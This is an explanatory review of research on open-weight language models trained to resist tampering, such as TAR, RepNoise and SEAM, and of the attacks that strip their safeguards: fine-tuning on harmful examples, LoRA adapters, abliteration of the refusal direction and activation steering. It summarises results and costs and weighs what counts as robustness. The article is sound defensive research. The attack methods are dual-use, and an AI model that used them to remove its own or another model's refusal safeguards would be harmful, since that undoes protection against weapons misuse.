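# Low-rank, weight-edit and activation attacks on models trained to resist fine-tuning

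## Open weights, safeguards and the ways a model can be changed

An open-weight model is a language model whose parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and change. Examples include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Before release, developers usually train such a model to withhold harmful help, and this kind of trained-in property is called a safeguard. Anyone who downloads the model can then try to remove the safeguard. Tampering is any change to the model's weights or internal activations that weakens a safeguard. The best-known form is fine-tuning, which is further training, usually short, on new examples.

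Researchers have responded by trying to build models whose safeguards survive fine-tuning. Most of these defences were developed against an attacker who fine-tunes all the weights at once. A model that withstands this attack may still be vulnerable to other ways of changing it, some of which take much less compute.

### Weights and activations

A language model of the usual kind, a transformer, is a long chain of arithmetic. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, passes these lists through a few dozen layers, and ends with a probability for every possible next token. The weights are the numbers that fix this arithmetic. A "7B" model has about 7 billion of them, mostly arranged in matrices, and they stay the same whatever the prompt. The activations are the intermediate results, which the model computes afresh each time. In the simplest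 case a layer takes an activation vector *x* and multiplies it by a weight matrix *W*:

*y* = *Wx*

Here *W* consists of weights, and *x* and *y* are activations. An attacker can change *W* in several ways, or leave *W* unchanged and change *x* or *y* while the model runs.

Each token also has one main vector, several thousand numbers long, that runs through the whole model. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back in, so a vector *h* becomes *h* + *f*(*h*), where *f* is what the layer computes. This running total is called the residual stream. Later layers use the results of earlier ones through it, so an early change can affect everything downstream. One direction in the residual stream, called the refusal direction, separates harmful from harmless prompts and has a considerable effect on whether the model refuses.

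Training sets the weights by gradient descent. A loss function *L* measures how badly the model predicts the training text. The gradient of *L* gives, for every weight, how much the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly, and training then moves each weight a little the other way:

new weights = old weights − η × gradient of *L*

η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. If it is very small, the model hardly changes, and if it is too large, the steps overshoot and can wreck abilities the model already had. Developers use this update rule to add safeguards, and attackers use it with different examples to remove them. Attackers can also choose the learning rate, so a defence that holds at one value may fail at another.

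### Refusal, unlearning and filters

The two kinds of safeguard that recur in this literature are refusal training and unlearning. Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests, but the model may still have the knowledge needed to answer them. Unlearning tries to remove that knowledge from a model that has already been trained. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue in *The WMDP Benchmark* that, with unlearning, even a user who gets past the refusals could not get hazardous knowledge from the model.

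Despite its name, unlearning may not remove hazardous information from a model's weights. Li and colleagues' method, first called CUT and later RMU, trains the model so that hazardous text pushes its activations along a chosen direction, while a second loss term keeps activations on harmless text close to those of the original model. This disrupts how the model processes hazardous material, but the information may still be in the weights. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) found that unlearning methods often leave the information in place and easy to recover. Li and colleagues also had in mind an easier setting to defend, in which a company unlearns the hazardous material and then serves the model without releasing the weights, whereas someone who has the weights can keep training the model.

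Companies that serve models from their own computers have further protection. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, distinguish defences built into the model, such as refusal training, from system-level defences around it, such as filters that check inputs and outputs. A filter is separate software, so someone who downloads a model can run it without one. The developer also can't monitor how the downloaded model is used, because the prompts never reach its servers.

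A developer also cannot recall an open-weight model after release. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note that OpenAI returned GPT-4o to an earlier version after an April 2025 update made it excessively flattering. OpenAI cannot do the same with the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which by their count had over 3 million monthly downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. They also report thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Any protection an open-weight model keeps must therefore be in its weights, which the attacker controls.

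### Four ways to change a model

| Kind of change | What the attacker alters | Access needed | Computation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-parameter fine-tuning | Every weight, by gradient descent on new examples | The weights, or a company's fine-tuning service | The most: memory for several numbers per weight |
| Adapter, usually LoRA | A small added set of weights, with the original ones frozen | The same | Far less: often a single graphics processor (GPU) |
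| Direct weight edit | Selected weights, by a calculation that replaces training | The weights | Typically some runs of the model on sample prompts, then matrix arithmetic |
| Change to activations | The intermediate results while the model runs; the weights stay as they were | The weights, and control of the code that runs them | Little more than running the model, unless the attacker searches for the best change |

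The methods in the first two rows differ greatly in how much memory they need. With the common Adam optimizer, full-parameter fine-tuning has to store each weight, its gradient and two running averages. For a 70B model, at two bytes a number, that takes 560 gigabytes, and in practice often more. In *Shadow Alignment*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned all the weights of 7B and 13B models on a machine with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs, and left larger models for later because of hardware limits. LoRA needs gradients and averages only for the small set of weights it adds, and the frozen weights can be compressed to 8 or even 4 bits each. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) put the requirement for a 70B model at roughly 70 to 80 gigabytes with 8-bit weights and at least 35 with 4-bit weights, so one high-end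 GPU is enough.

Direct edits to the weights, in their basic form, don't use gradient descent. The best-known method, abliteration, estimates the refusal direction and projects it out of the weight matrices. Another, pruning, deletes selected neurons or low-rank components. Activation steering can use the same refusal direction without changing the weights, because the attacker's code adds or subtracts a vector from the activations as the model runs. Hosted chat services normally don't let users do this, but someone running the model on their own machine can do it with a modest amount of programming.

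### How researchers score an attack

The standard measure of unlearning is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark from Li and colleagues, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. Their 2024 paper gives a count of 4,157 questions, while *Exploration Hacking* (2026) gives 3,668. To avoid publishing dangerous material, the question writers asked about its precursors, neighbours and components. Guessing scores 25%, so a fall from 65% to 30% removes 35 of the 40 points that the model had above chance.

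WMDP measures a model's knowledge, which only approximates how dangerous the model is. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks what a malicious user needs, but that a model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine the facts into a working sequence of steps. Case studies by Qi and colleagues weaken the claim about low scores, since WMDP accuracy was sometimes uncorrelated with whether a model had truly unlearned a category of weapons knowledge.

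For refusal, the usual figure is the attack success rate. Mazeika and colleagues define it for a harmful behaviour *y*, a model *f* and *N* test prompts as

ASR = (1/*N*) Σ *c*(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*)

where *f*(*x*ᵢ) is the model's answer to prompt *x*ᵢ and the judge *c* returns 1 if the answer carries out the behaviour and 0 if it does not. They had attacks in mind that work through cleverly written prompts. In tampering research the attack usually lies in the altered model, and the prompts can be ordinary harmful requests.

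The prompts come from several collections. HarmBench has 510 behaviours, of which 400 are text only. AdvBench, an older set of 520 instructions, is popular but rather poor. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) counted 24 requests for bomb-making instructions in it. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) describes *BeaverTails* (2023) as a dataset of prompts and answers with separate human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. Some tampering studies use BeaverTails with a classifier and report average harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1, which is not quite the same as a success rate.

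The choice of judge affects the measured success rate at least as much as the choice of prompts. The crudest judges search the answer for stock refusal phrases and count any answer without one as a success. Mazeika and colleagues found that, with such judges, changing only the length of the answers could move the success rate by up to 30%. Success rates are therefore hard to compare between papers that use different judges, even when they use the same prompts.

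StrongREJECT, the benchmark of Souly and colleagues, has 313 prompts and a judge that also grades the content of an answer:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 0 or 1. A language model rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 1 to 5, and the formula uses these ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1. An answer without a refusal that gets 3 for specificity and 5 for convincingness scores (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75. An incoherent answer scores 0, the same as a refusal. Souly and colleagues compared several judges with human ratings of 1,361 answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, phrase-matching overstated harmfulness by 0.48 on average, while their own rubric and the HarmBench classifier were each off by about 0.01.

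General ability has to be measured separately, and most papers use MMLU, a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects that again has four options per question, so guessing scores about 25%. If an attacker trains a model so roughly that it produces only gibberish, the model no longer refuses anything, and a phrase-matching judge records total success even though the model is useless for harm or anything else. StrongREJECT catches gibberish but can miss subtler damage, because an answer can be specific, convincing and wrong.

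In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) therefore count a model as successfully tampered only if it complies with more unsafe requests while largely keeping its general capabilities. Their main comparison allows a relative loss of at most 10% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options. When they dropped this limit and chose the full-parameter attack with the highest StrongREJECT score, Qwen3-8B fell from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro. Such a model looks harmful by the compliance measure, but its answers may be of little practical use.

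Defences also need to be tested on both WMDP and MMLU. A model that has lost its general capabilities answers WMDP questions at random and scores about 25%, as a perfectly unlearned model would. A low WMDP score is therefore weak evidence of successful unlearning without an MMLU score.

### The 2023 attacks on ordinary chat models

Three papers from October 2023 showed how little it took to undo refusal training. Qi, Zeng and colleagues, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on 100 harmful examples. The share of test requests that got answers with the highest harmfulness rating rose from 0.3% to 80.0% with full-parameter fine-tuning and to 80.6% with LoRA. Even fine-tuning on Alpaca, a harmless instruction dataset, raised it to 16.1%. Yang and colleagues used 100 examples and about one GPU-hour on eight chat models from five organisations,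 with full-parameter fine-tuning only. Violation rates, which had ranged from 0 to 25.5%, rose to between 98 and 99.5%, and MMLU scores barely changed. Lermen and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune the larger 70B Llama 2-Chat for under $200. The fine-tuned model refused 5 of AdvBench's 520 requests, and its MMLU score was 0.63, compared with 0.62 before fine-tuning.

Lermen and colleagues detected AdvBench refusals by matching phrases, so their figure is a rate of non-refusal and is weaker evidence about the quality of the answers. The judge in the Qi paper did grade quality, and the results were similar. On an ordinary chat model, the harmful-example attack therefore worked almost equally well with full-parameter fine-tuning and LoRA.

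These results shaped later defences, including TAR (Tamper Attack Resistance), which simulates fine-tuning attacks while training the safeguard. Lermen and colleagues had suggested a more modest goal of guaranteeing that a model resists LoRA up to a certain rank (roughly, the size of the adapter).

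## How models are trained to resist full-parameter fine-tuning

A defence against fine-tuning has to keep working while someone else trains the model further. Three designs recur in the literature. TAR simulates attacks while it trains the safeguard, RepNoise scrambles the model's activations on harmful text, and SEAM arranges the model's gradients so that training on harmful data damages the model.

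### Self-destructing models and meta-learning

The idea of building this resistance into a language model's weights goes back to a small experiment. Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, wanted a model that would be no better than random weights as a starting point for a harmful task. For an attacker with *n* training examples *D*ₙ, they measured the model's advantage as

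advantage = max *M*(*f*(θ, *D*ₙ)) − max *M*(*f*(θ_random, *D*ₙ))

θ stands for the model's weights, *f* is a way of adapting them, *M* is performance on the harmful task, and each maximum is over all the ways of adapting the model that the attacker can afford to try. If the advantage is zero or less, the attacker gains nothing by downloading the model.

A defender can't train against everything an attacker might try, so Henderson and colleagues trained against a smaller proxy set of fine-tuning runs. Their algorithm, MLAC, adapts meta-learning, which researchers often use to search for starting weights from which a few steps of training give good results on a new task, to search for weights from which training on a harmful task goes badly. An inner loop fine-tunes a copy of the model on the harmful task for several steps. An outer loop then adjusts the original weights so that a copy fine-tuned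 from them does worse on that task, while the original model keeps its performance on a desired task.

Henderson and colleagues tested training against simulated fine-tuning on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, using a collection of professional biographies. The model had to stay good at identifying a person's profession but become hard to train to identify gender. Each simulated attacker had 50 tries at finding good training settings, but the blocked model still learned to identify gender about as poorly as a model with random weights. An older method, which removes information from the activations without simulating fine-tuning, had no visible effect once the attacker began to train. Simulating 16 fine-tuning steps during training was enough to resist attackers who trained for up to 1,000 steps. The researchers left stronger attackers, including those who use adapters, to future work.

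### TAR: training against simulated attacks

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) applied this approach to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model. The paper assumes an attacker with full access to the weights but only enough compute for about 1,000 to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, far less than training a comparable model from scratch would take.

TAR first adds an ordinary safeguard. For hazardous knowledge, this is an unlearning method called random mapping. It assigns each token a fixed random vector and trains the model to align the token's residual-stream activations with that vector on hazardous text. A second loss term preserves the model's predictions on harmless text. Random mapping alone cuts WMDP biosecurity accuracy to 27.3%, but fine-tuning attacks raise it to 61.6% on average.

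The resistance comes from the next stage, which for hazardous knowledge repeats these steps 750 times:

1. Pick one of the training attacks and fine-tune a copy of the model with it for 64 steps.
2. At intervals along those 64 steps, compute a tamper-resistance loss on hazardous text that the attack did not use.
3. Compute a retain loss on harmless text, using the original weights.
4. Throw away the attacked copy and update the original weights to reduce both losses.

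Using many points from one simulated attack saves a great deal of computation, because each point also serves as the end of a shorter attack. In symbols, TAR looks for weights θ that minimize

λ_TR · E[ *L*_TR(attack(θ)) ] + λ_retain · *L*_retain(θ)

E is the average over the training attacks, and the two λs set how much each loss counts. The tamper-resistance loss *L*_TR applies to the weights after an attack, attack(θ), while the retain loss applies to the weights the developer will release.

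This objective is hard to minimize directly. An attack adds some change Δ to the weights, so attack(θ) = θ + Δ(θ), and Δ itself depends on where the attack started. By the chain rule, the exact gradient of the first term is

(*I* + ∂Δ/∂θ)ᵀ ∇*L*_TR(θ + Δ)

where *I* is the identity matrix. Computing ∂Δ/∂θ would mean differentiating through all 64 steps of the attack, which is far too expensive for a model of this size. TAR uses a straight-through approximation, which treats Δ as a constant and drops that term. In practice it computes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the original ones. In other words, TAR moves the starting point in the direction that would have made the attacked copy safer.

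### Why TAR maximizes entropy

One choice for *L*_TR, used in MLAC, is the attacker's own loss with its sign reversed. An attacker who fine-tunes on hazardous text minimizes cross-entropy, −log *p*(correct token), so the defender maximizes it. Tamirisa and colleagues found that this can make training diverge, because cross-entropy has no upper limit. They also found that the model learned to produce a very high loss in the first few steps of the simulated attack and a low one afterwards, which slows an attacker only briefly.

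They therefore maximize the entropy of the model's predictions on hazardous text:

*H*(*p*) = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gives token *i*. Entropy is highest when every token is equally likely. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so the maximum is log 128,256, or about 11.76. At that point the attacker's cross-entropy is also 11.76, whatever the correct token is. With this loss, the attacker's curve eventually became flat and high throughout the simulated attack.

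The effect lasted well beyond 64 steps. In one 1,000-step test attack, the attacker's loss never fell below 7. The same attack on a model with a standard unlearning safeguard recovered the hazardous knowledge in under 20 steps. Longer simulated attacks also produced longer plateaus. But when Tamirisa and colleagues repeated the 1,000-step attack with the data in different orders, the plateau was consistent only for about the first 500 steps. Qi and colleagues had pointed out this sensitivity to data order.

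The retain loss has to keep all this from ruining the model. For harmless text *x* it is

*L*_retain = *L*_LM(θ, *x*) + ‖*h*_θ(*x*) − *h*₀(*x*)‖²

*L*_LM is the usual prediction loss, *h*_θ(*x*) is the model's residual-stream activations, and *h*₀(*x*) is those activations at the start of this stage.

### TAR's results

In the biosecurity tests, Tamirisa and colleagues ran 26 fine-tuning attacks of 500 steps each. After the attacks, their defended model averaged 35.2% accuracy on WMDP, compared with 70.5% for the undefended model. A model unlearned with RMU, the method of Li and colleagues, went back up to 64.9%. They used 24 attacks in each of the other two domains.

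| Domain | WMDP, undefended | WMDP with TAR, before attack | WMDP with TAR, after attack | MMLU, undefended | MMLU with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

The MMLU scores exclude the subjects closest to each hazardous domain. In biosecurity, TAR lowers MMLU by 12.6 points before any attack, a large loss for a general-purpose release. A smaller λ_TR preserved more ability but gave less protection, with MMLU at 62.5% and WMDP accuracy after attack at 39.9%.

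At least part of TAR's low WMDP accuracy after attacks may come from the attacks breaking the model. Tamirisa and colleagues report that, where TAR kept WMDP accuracy low after an attack, accuracy on the harmless subjects was low too. They consider this acceptable because keeping the model useful after tampering is the attacker's problem. But the same damage could also hurt an honest user whose training data happened to contain some of the hazardous material. Fine-tuning on clean economics text worked normally, raising accuracy on economics questions from 59.7% to 64.7% while WMDP biosecurity accuracy rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%.

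TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. For this task, its tamper-resistance loss uses direct preference optimization, a standard method, to train the attacked model to favor refusals over harmful answers. After fine-tuning, the average attack success rate was 63.9% in the results table (the text gives 61.7%), compared with 72.5% for the ordinary chat model. Before any tampering, the rate was higher for the TAR model (31.4%) than for the ordinary chat model (14.7%).

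### The attacks TAR trained and tested against

TAR's biosecurity training simulated six attacks, all of them full-parameter. Each paired one of three text sources with one of two learning rates. Two of the sources were collections of biology text, and the third began with harmless text and then switched to biology. Tamirisa and colleagues added this sequence after it broke an earlier version of the defence. All six attacks used the same optimizer, batch size and length.

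The 26 test attacks were more varied, with four optimizers, several learning rates and batch sizes, and a hazardous dataset not used in TAR's training. But 24 of them were again full-parameter, and the other two used LoRA. The attacks on refusal, three in training and five in testing, were all full-parameter. None of the tests edited the weights directly or changed the activations at run time.

Because only two of the 26 attacks used LoRA, the overall average is a poor measure of resistance to it. If the defence had failed completely against both, restoring the full 70.5%, the 24 full-parameter attacks would have averaged 32.3%, only about 3 points below the reported 35.2%. Tamirisa and colleagues note that resistance to LoRA varied.

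TAR's objective also covers only full-parameter attacks. It controls the entropy of predictions at points along simulated attacks of this kind. A LoRA attack replaces a weight matrix *W* with *W* + *BA*, where *B* and *A* are small matrices, and trains only *B* and *A*. Full-parameter fine-tuning could in principle reach the same weights, but it normally takes a different path. The objective doesn't measure the loss along the LoRA path, so any resistance to LoRA must come from generalization. So must any resistance to attacks that project a direction out of the weights or change activations by hand.

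### RepNoise: pushing harmful representations toward noise

RepNoise doesn't simulate an attack. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, started from evidence that ordinary safety training leaves harmful capabilities in place and merely routes around them. They tried to remove the information itself from the model's representations, meaning its activations on harmful text. Their loss has three parts:

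*L* = *L*_stability + α · *L*_noise − β · *L*_harmful

RepNoise trains the model with a loss that has three terms. The stability term preserves predictions on harmless text, the noise term pushes the model's activations on harmful answers towards random draws from a normal distribution, and the third makes the model worse at predicting harmful answers. RepNoise applies the noise and harmful-answer terms at every layer. This matters because the defence gave no protection when Rosati and colleagues kept the first ten or so layers fixed while training it.

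In tests on Llama-2-7b-chat, fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples from BeaverTails raised the undefended model's harmfulness score from 0.05 to between 0.47 and 0.74 on a 0-to-1 scale, depending on the attack. The RepNoise model ended between 0.08 and 0.13. RepNoise barely changed the MMLU score, which went from 0.46 to 0.45, but full compliance with safe requests that merely sound dangerous fell from 88% to 71%, a drop that the capability benchmarks did not reveal.

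The main comparison used the same examples for the defence and the attack, which is the best case for the defender. RepNoise also resisted attacks using categories of harm left out of its training, as long as the examples came from BeaverTails. It failed when the attack data came from a different dataset. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful questions from HEx-PHI raised harmfulness to 0.74, whereas 100 BeaverTails examples left it at 0.06. A high enough learning rate also broke the defence, and in some cases changing only the random seed determined whether an attack worked. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, suggests that defences added before release may have similar limits against adaptive attacks, which are chosen with knowledge of the defence.

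Rosati and colleagues justify the noise term with a theoretical argument that training is less likely to reach weights that produce harmful output if the activations carry no information about the harmful input. The argument relies on a simplified model of training that leaves out some terms which, as they acknowledge, could matter a lot. The loss they use also doesn't guarantee that the activations carry no such information. It compares a whole batch of activations with noise, and a batch can look random as a group even though each activation still depends on its input. In their tests, a simple classifier trained on the activations was worse at telling harmful inputs from harmless ones after RepNoise, which suggests that some of the information was removed but doesn't establish that all of it was.

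RepNoise controls the distribution of activations on a particular set of harmful texts, at the released weights. It does not directly constrain activations on other kinds of harmful text, or what happens once the weights change, whatever the method. Rosati and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning as a form of tampering and left attacks on the activations to future work.

### SEAM: making harmful training damage the model

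*Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) argues that earlier defences slow harmful fine-tuning but leave the attacker's gradient pointing in a direction that helps the attack, so a stronger attack still succeeds. Its method, SEAM, takes the earlier idea of a self-destructing model more literally by training the model so that following this gradient wrecks its general abilities.

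Let *g*ₐ be the gradient of the loss on harmful data and *g*_b the gradient on benign data. SEAM's central loss term is the cosine of the angle between them:

*L*_sd = (*g*ₐ · *g*_b) / (‖*g*ₐ‖ ‖*g*_b‖)

Minimizing it pushes the two gradients toward opposite directions. If an attacker then takes a small step of size η against *g*ₐ, the benign loss changes as follows:

*L*_b(θ − η*g*ₐ) ≈ *L*_b(θ) − η (*g*ₐ · *g*_b)

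When the dot product is negative, every step that improves the model's harmful answers also raises the benign loss, making the model worse at ordinary text. Two other loss terms support this one. The first makes the model worse at predicting harmful answers, so the attacker needs more steps and does more damage to the model. The second trains the model to refuse harmful requests. Without it, the model lost its general abilities during the defence training itself.

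Minimizing *L*_sd requires second derivatives, which measure how a gradient changes as the weights change. For a 7B model, the full matrix of second derivatives would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. SEAM needs only the product of this matrix with a vector, which it estimates by computing the gradient at two nearby sets of weights and taking the difference.

Wang and colleagues attacked undefended and SEAM-trained versions of Llama-2-7b by fine-tuning them on 1,000 harmful examples at five learning rates. The undefended model's harmfulness score rose from 5% to between 47% and 80%, while its average on four general benchmarks stayed around 50%. The SEAM model's harmfulness score never exceeded 6%. Its benchmark average fell from 50.8% before the attack to 47.9% at the lowest learning rate and about 26% at the two highest, where it produced strings of disconnected words. Removing *L*_sd from SEAM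 training prevented this collapse, which is good evidence that the opposed gradients cause it. Further training on 10,000 examples did not repair a collapsed model.

Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10% while its benchmark average stays above 30%. None of the attacks in their main tests on Llama-2-7b met this criterion, but one attack on each of two other models did. Llama 3.2 3B reached 17.5% harmfulness with a benchmark average of 40.4%, and Llama 3.1 8B reached 12.6% with 35.5%, although the same attacks raised the undefended models to about 78% harmfulness.

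SEAM controls the angle between the benign and harmful gradients at the released weights. If an attacker moves the weights in another direction *d*, the benign loss changes by roughly *g*_b · *d*, where *g*_b is the benign gradient, and SEAM's objective doesn't fix the sign of that product. An adapter generally moves the weights in a different direction from full-parameter training, so the objective alone doesn't guarantee resistance to LoRA, though SEAM did resist the LoRA attacks that Wang and colleagues tried. They also tested abliteration, which projects the refusal direction out of the weights and doesn't follow the harmful gradient. It worked almost as well on the SEAM model as on the undefended model.

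## Three views on what counts as robustness

SEAM withstood harmful fine-tuning on Llama-2-7b but gave almost no protection against abliteration. Researchers define "robust" differently, so they could call SEAM a robust defence with a known gap or not robust at all. Some count resistance within stated limits as real, though partial, robustness. Others hold that resistance is not security if an attacker can remove the safeguard by another ordinary method. A third view is that the field should focus more on what a model knows and less on how hard it is to train. Researchers often hold more than one of these views, and Qi and colleagues give arguments for all three.

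### Resistance within stated limits

Tamirisa and colleagues assume that TAR's attackers have limited compute, because someone with a significant fraction of the compute used in pretraining (the long first stage of training, on general text) could train their own model without safeguards. Nothing built into the released model could prevent that. They call a safeguard tamper-resistant if the model stays safe after a broad range of strong attacks below that compute level, and they suggest measuring progress by the number and strength of the attacks that a defence survives. By this measure, robustness is a matter of degree, and a defence that fails against some attacks can still improve on earlier ones.

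"Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs" claims more in its abstract than in its appendix. The abstract describes safeguards that hold even after hundreds of fine-tuning steps. The appendix says that such a defence raises an attacker's initial costs, that attackers can eventually get around it, and that developers should treat it as a "supplement" to other efforts against misuse. The paper also argues that tort law requires developers to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, and that a developer whose safeguards anyone can easily remove may fall short of that. This argument needs only partial resistance, because a precaution can be reasonable without being unbeatable.

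Partial resistance is most clearly useful when nobody is attacking. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, separate a "safety regime", where the aim is to prevent accidental misuse, from a "security regime" with motivated attackers. In the safety regime, a user might innocently fine-tune a model and weaken its refusals by mistake, or a training process might unintentionally reward unsafe behaviour. Slowing harmful training helps in both cases. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues are much less hopeful about the security regime, where they think even a defence that forces attackers to spend heavily on training would deter only those with little skill or money, and would not stop a state developing weapons. They also prove that a knowledgeable attacker can undo a broad class of these defences, including their own, by making the model larger.

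The 2023 experiment with the harmless Alpaca dataset showed that such accidents happen. To prevent them, a defence only has to cover the changes honest users make, but these include LoRA, which someone with a single GPU is likely to use. A defence that works only against full-parameter fine-tuning would therefore miss many accidents too.

Qi and colleagues similarly distinguish average-case safety from worst-case security. They think most stakeholders want both but care more about security, because a safeguard that fails against a malicious user doesn't prevent the harm. They accept that a security claim can have limits, and they compare it to the rating of a household safe. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert using a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating doesn't cover explosives or longer attacks, but buyers can still find it useful. A paper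 on tamper resistance could likewise state which parts of the model the attacker may change, with what data and for how many steps.

The comparison with burglary is imperfect, because a burglar delayed for fifteen minutes might be caught, while nobody interrupts an attacker who has downloaded a model. Burglars also have to open each safe separately, whereas one person who strips the safeguards from a model can upload the result for everyone else to download. The thousands of modified models that Casper and colleagues counted suggest that people readily share such work. Much of the extra work that a defence creates may therefore fall only on the first successful attacker. A bounded claim can still be true, but its value for security depends on whether anyone willing to share the result will do that work.

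### Resistance that another ordinary method removes

Two of the attacks in TAR's original tests used the same data, learning rate and number of steps, and differed only in that one changed all the weights while the other used LoRA. The LoRA version largely broke the safeguard. Qi and colleagues reproduced this result and argue that it "could be considered a security failure" if LoRA is among the tools an attacker may use. They ask developers to list the tools that are in scope and search thoroughly for attacks that use them, but don't require a defence to withstand everything. If the developers claim durability in general, every way of modifying the weights is in scope, including pruning.

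This view also affects how researchers should add up results. Suppose they try *n* attacks, and *S*(*a*ᵢ(θ)) is the safety score of a model with weights θ after attack *a*ᵢ. They can report either of two figures:

average = (1/*n*) Σ *S*(*a*ᵢ(θ))

worst case = min *S*(*a*ᵢ(θ))

The average across attacks describes an attacker who picks a method at random. A real attacker can try several and keep the one that works, so the worst case is a better measure of security. The average also depends on which attacks are included. In the version of the TAR paper that Qi and colleagues examined, 20 of the 28 biosecurity attacks fine-tuned on the same dataset.

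Which methods count as ordinary is open to dispute. Tamirisa and colleagues define tampering attacks as those that directly modify the weights, but say that they focus on fine-tuning. LoRA fits both descriptions, so its success counts against TAR by the paper's own standard. Abliteration fits the definition but is not fine-tuning, and activation steering fits neither description because it leaves the weights unchanged. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, argue for judging defences by what attackers can do. Anyone who has the weights can use abliteration, and they will probably try it before fine-tuning because it takes little compute. This standard seems right for a developer deciding whether to release a model, but it is harsher for research intended to solve only part of the problem.

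### The precedent of the image classifiers

The worry that a defence might merely block one way of searching comes from earlier research on images. An image classifier takes a picture *x* and assigns it a label. An adversarial example is a slightly altered picture *x* + δ that looks the same to a person but gets the wrong label. To rule out obvious changes, researchers limit the size of δ:

‖δ‖ ≤ ε

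An attacker who has the classifier's weights can find a suitable δ by computing the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel and repeatedly adjusting the pixels to increase the loss. This is much like fine-tuning, except that the attacker changes the picture instead of the weights.

By 2018 this was the standard test, and several new defences appeared to pass it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine of them, all from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Each was presented as resisting an attacker with full access to the classifier, though without a mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on gradients that were useless to the attacker. Athalye and his colleagues broke six of these completely and one partly, within the limits each paper had set.

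One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of 0s and 1s showing which of several thresholds it exceeds. As a pixel gets brighter, this code stays constant and then jumps, so its gradient is either zero or undefined and doesn't help the attacker. A classifier with this defence had kept 50% accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues ran the classifier as usual but replaced the steps with smooth ramps when they computed the gradient, and accuracy fell to 0%. The defence's designers had also combined the encoding with adversarial training, in which a classifier learns from adversarial examples, and reported 80% accuracy. The new attack reduced this to 30%, compared with about 50% for adversarial training on its own, so adding the encoding had made the classifier less robust.

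*Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) points out that it can be hard to tell whether a defence has removed adversarial examples or only made them harder to find. Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs that a defence relies on obscured gradients. One is that an attack without access to gradients does better than one that uses them, even though the second attacker has strictly more information. They caution that the signs may not cover every case, but researchers went on to use them as a sufficient test, according to *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022). That paper argues that a defence can pass all five checks and still depend on obscured gradients.

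### How far the comparison goes

LoRA's success against TAR looks a lot like that warning sign. Since full-parameter fine-tuning could in principle reach any weights that LoRA can, the attacker's loss *L* satisfies

min over Δ of *L*(*W* + Δ) ≤ min over *B*, *A* of *L*(*W* + *BA*)

A perfect full-parameter attack could therefore never do worse than a perfect LoRA attack. If LoRA recovers the hazardous knowledge and full-parameter fine-tuning does not, harmful weights were within reach of the full-parameter attack, but gradient descent failed to find them. LoRA also resembles a technique that Athalye and colleagues propose for unusable gradients, in which the attacker writes the image as *x* = *h*(*z*) and searches over *z* instead of *x*. In both cases, the attacker looks for the same kind of result by adjusting different variables.

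Qi and colleagues also found direct evidence of a problem with TAR's gradients. In two full-parameter attacks that TAR could resist, the gradients were extremely large in the first few steps and the loss spiked. They suspect the resulting updates were big enough to damage the model. When they made the early steps gentler, the loss fell smoothly and the attack largely restored the model's accuracy on the hazardous questions.

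A classifier is robust for a given picture if no adversarial example exists within ε of it. No defence against fine-tuning open weights can offer an equivalent guarantee, though, because harmful weights always exist somewhere and the attacker may move the weights any distance. If a developer starts with ordinary weights θ₀ and adds a defence to get θ, the change Δ = θ₀ − θ removes the defence exactly. An attacker who doesn't know θ₀ can still look for other weights that work as well. Since a defence can only make this search harder, the existence of harmful weights doesn't make it fake. It should be judged by how much work the attacker needs when using the best available method.

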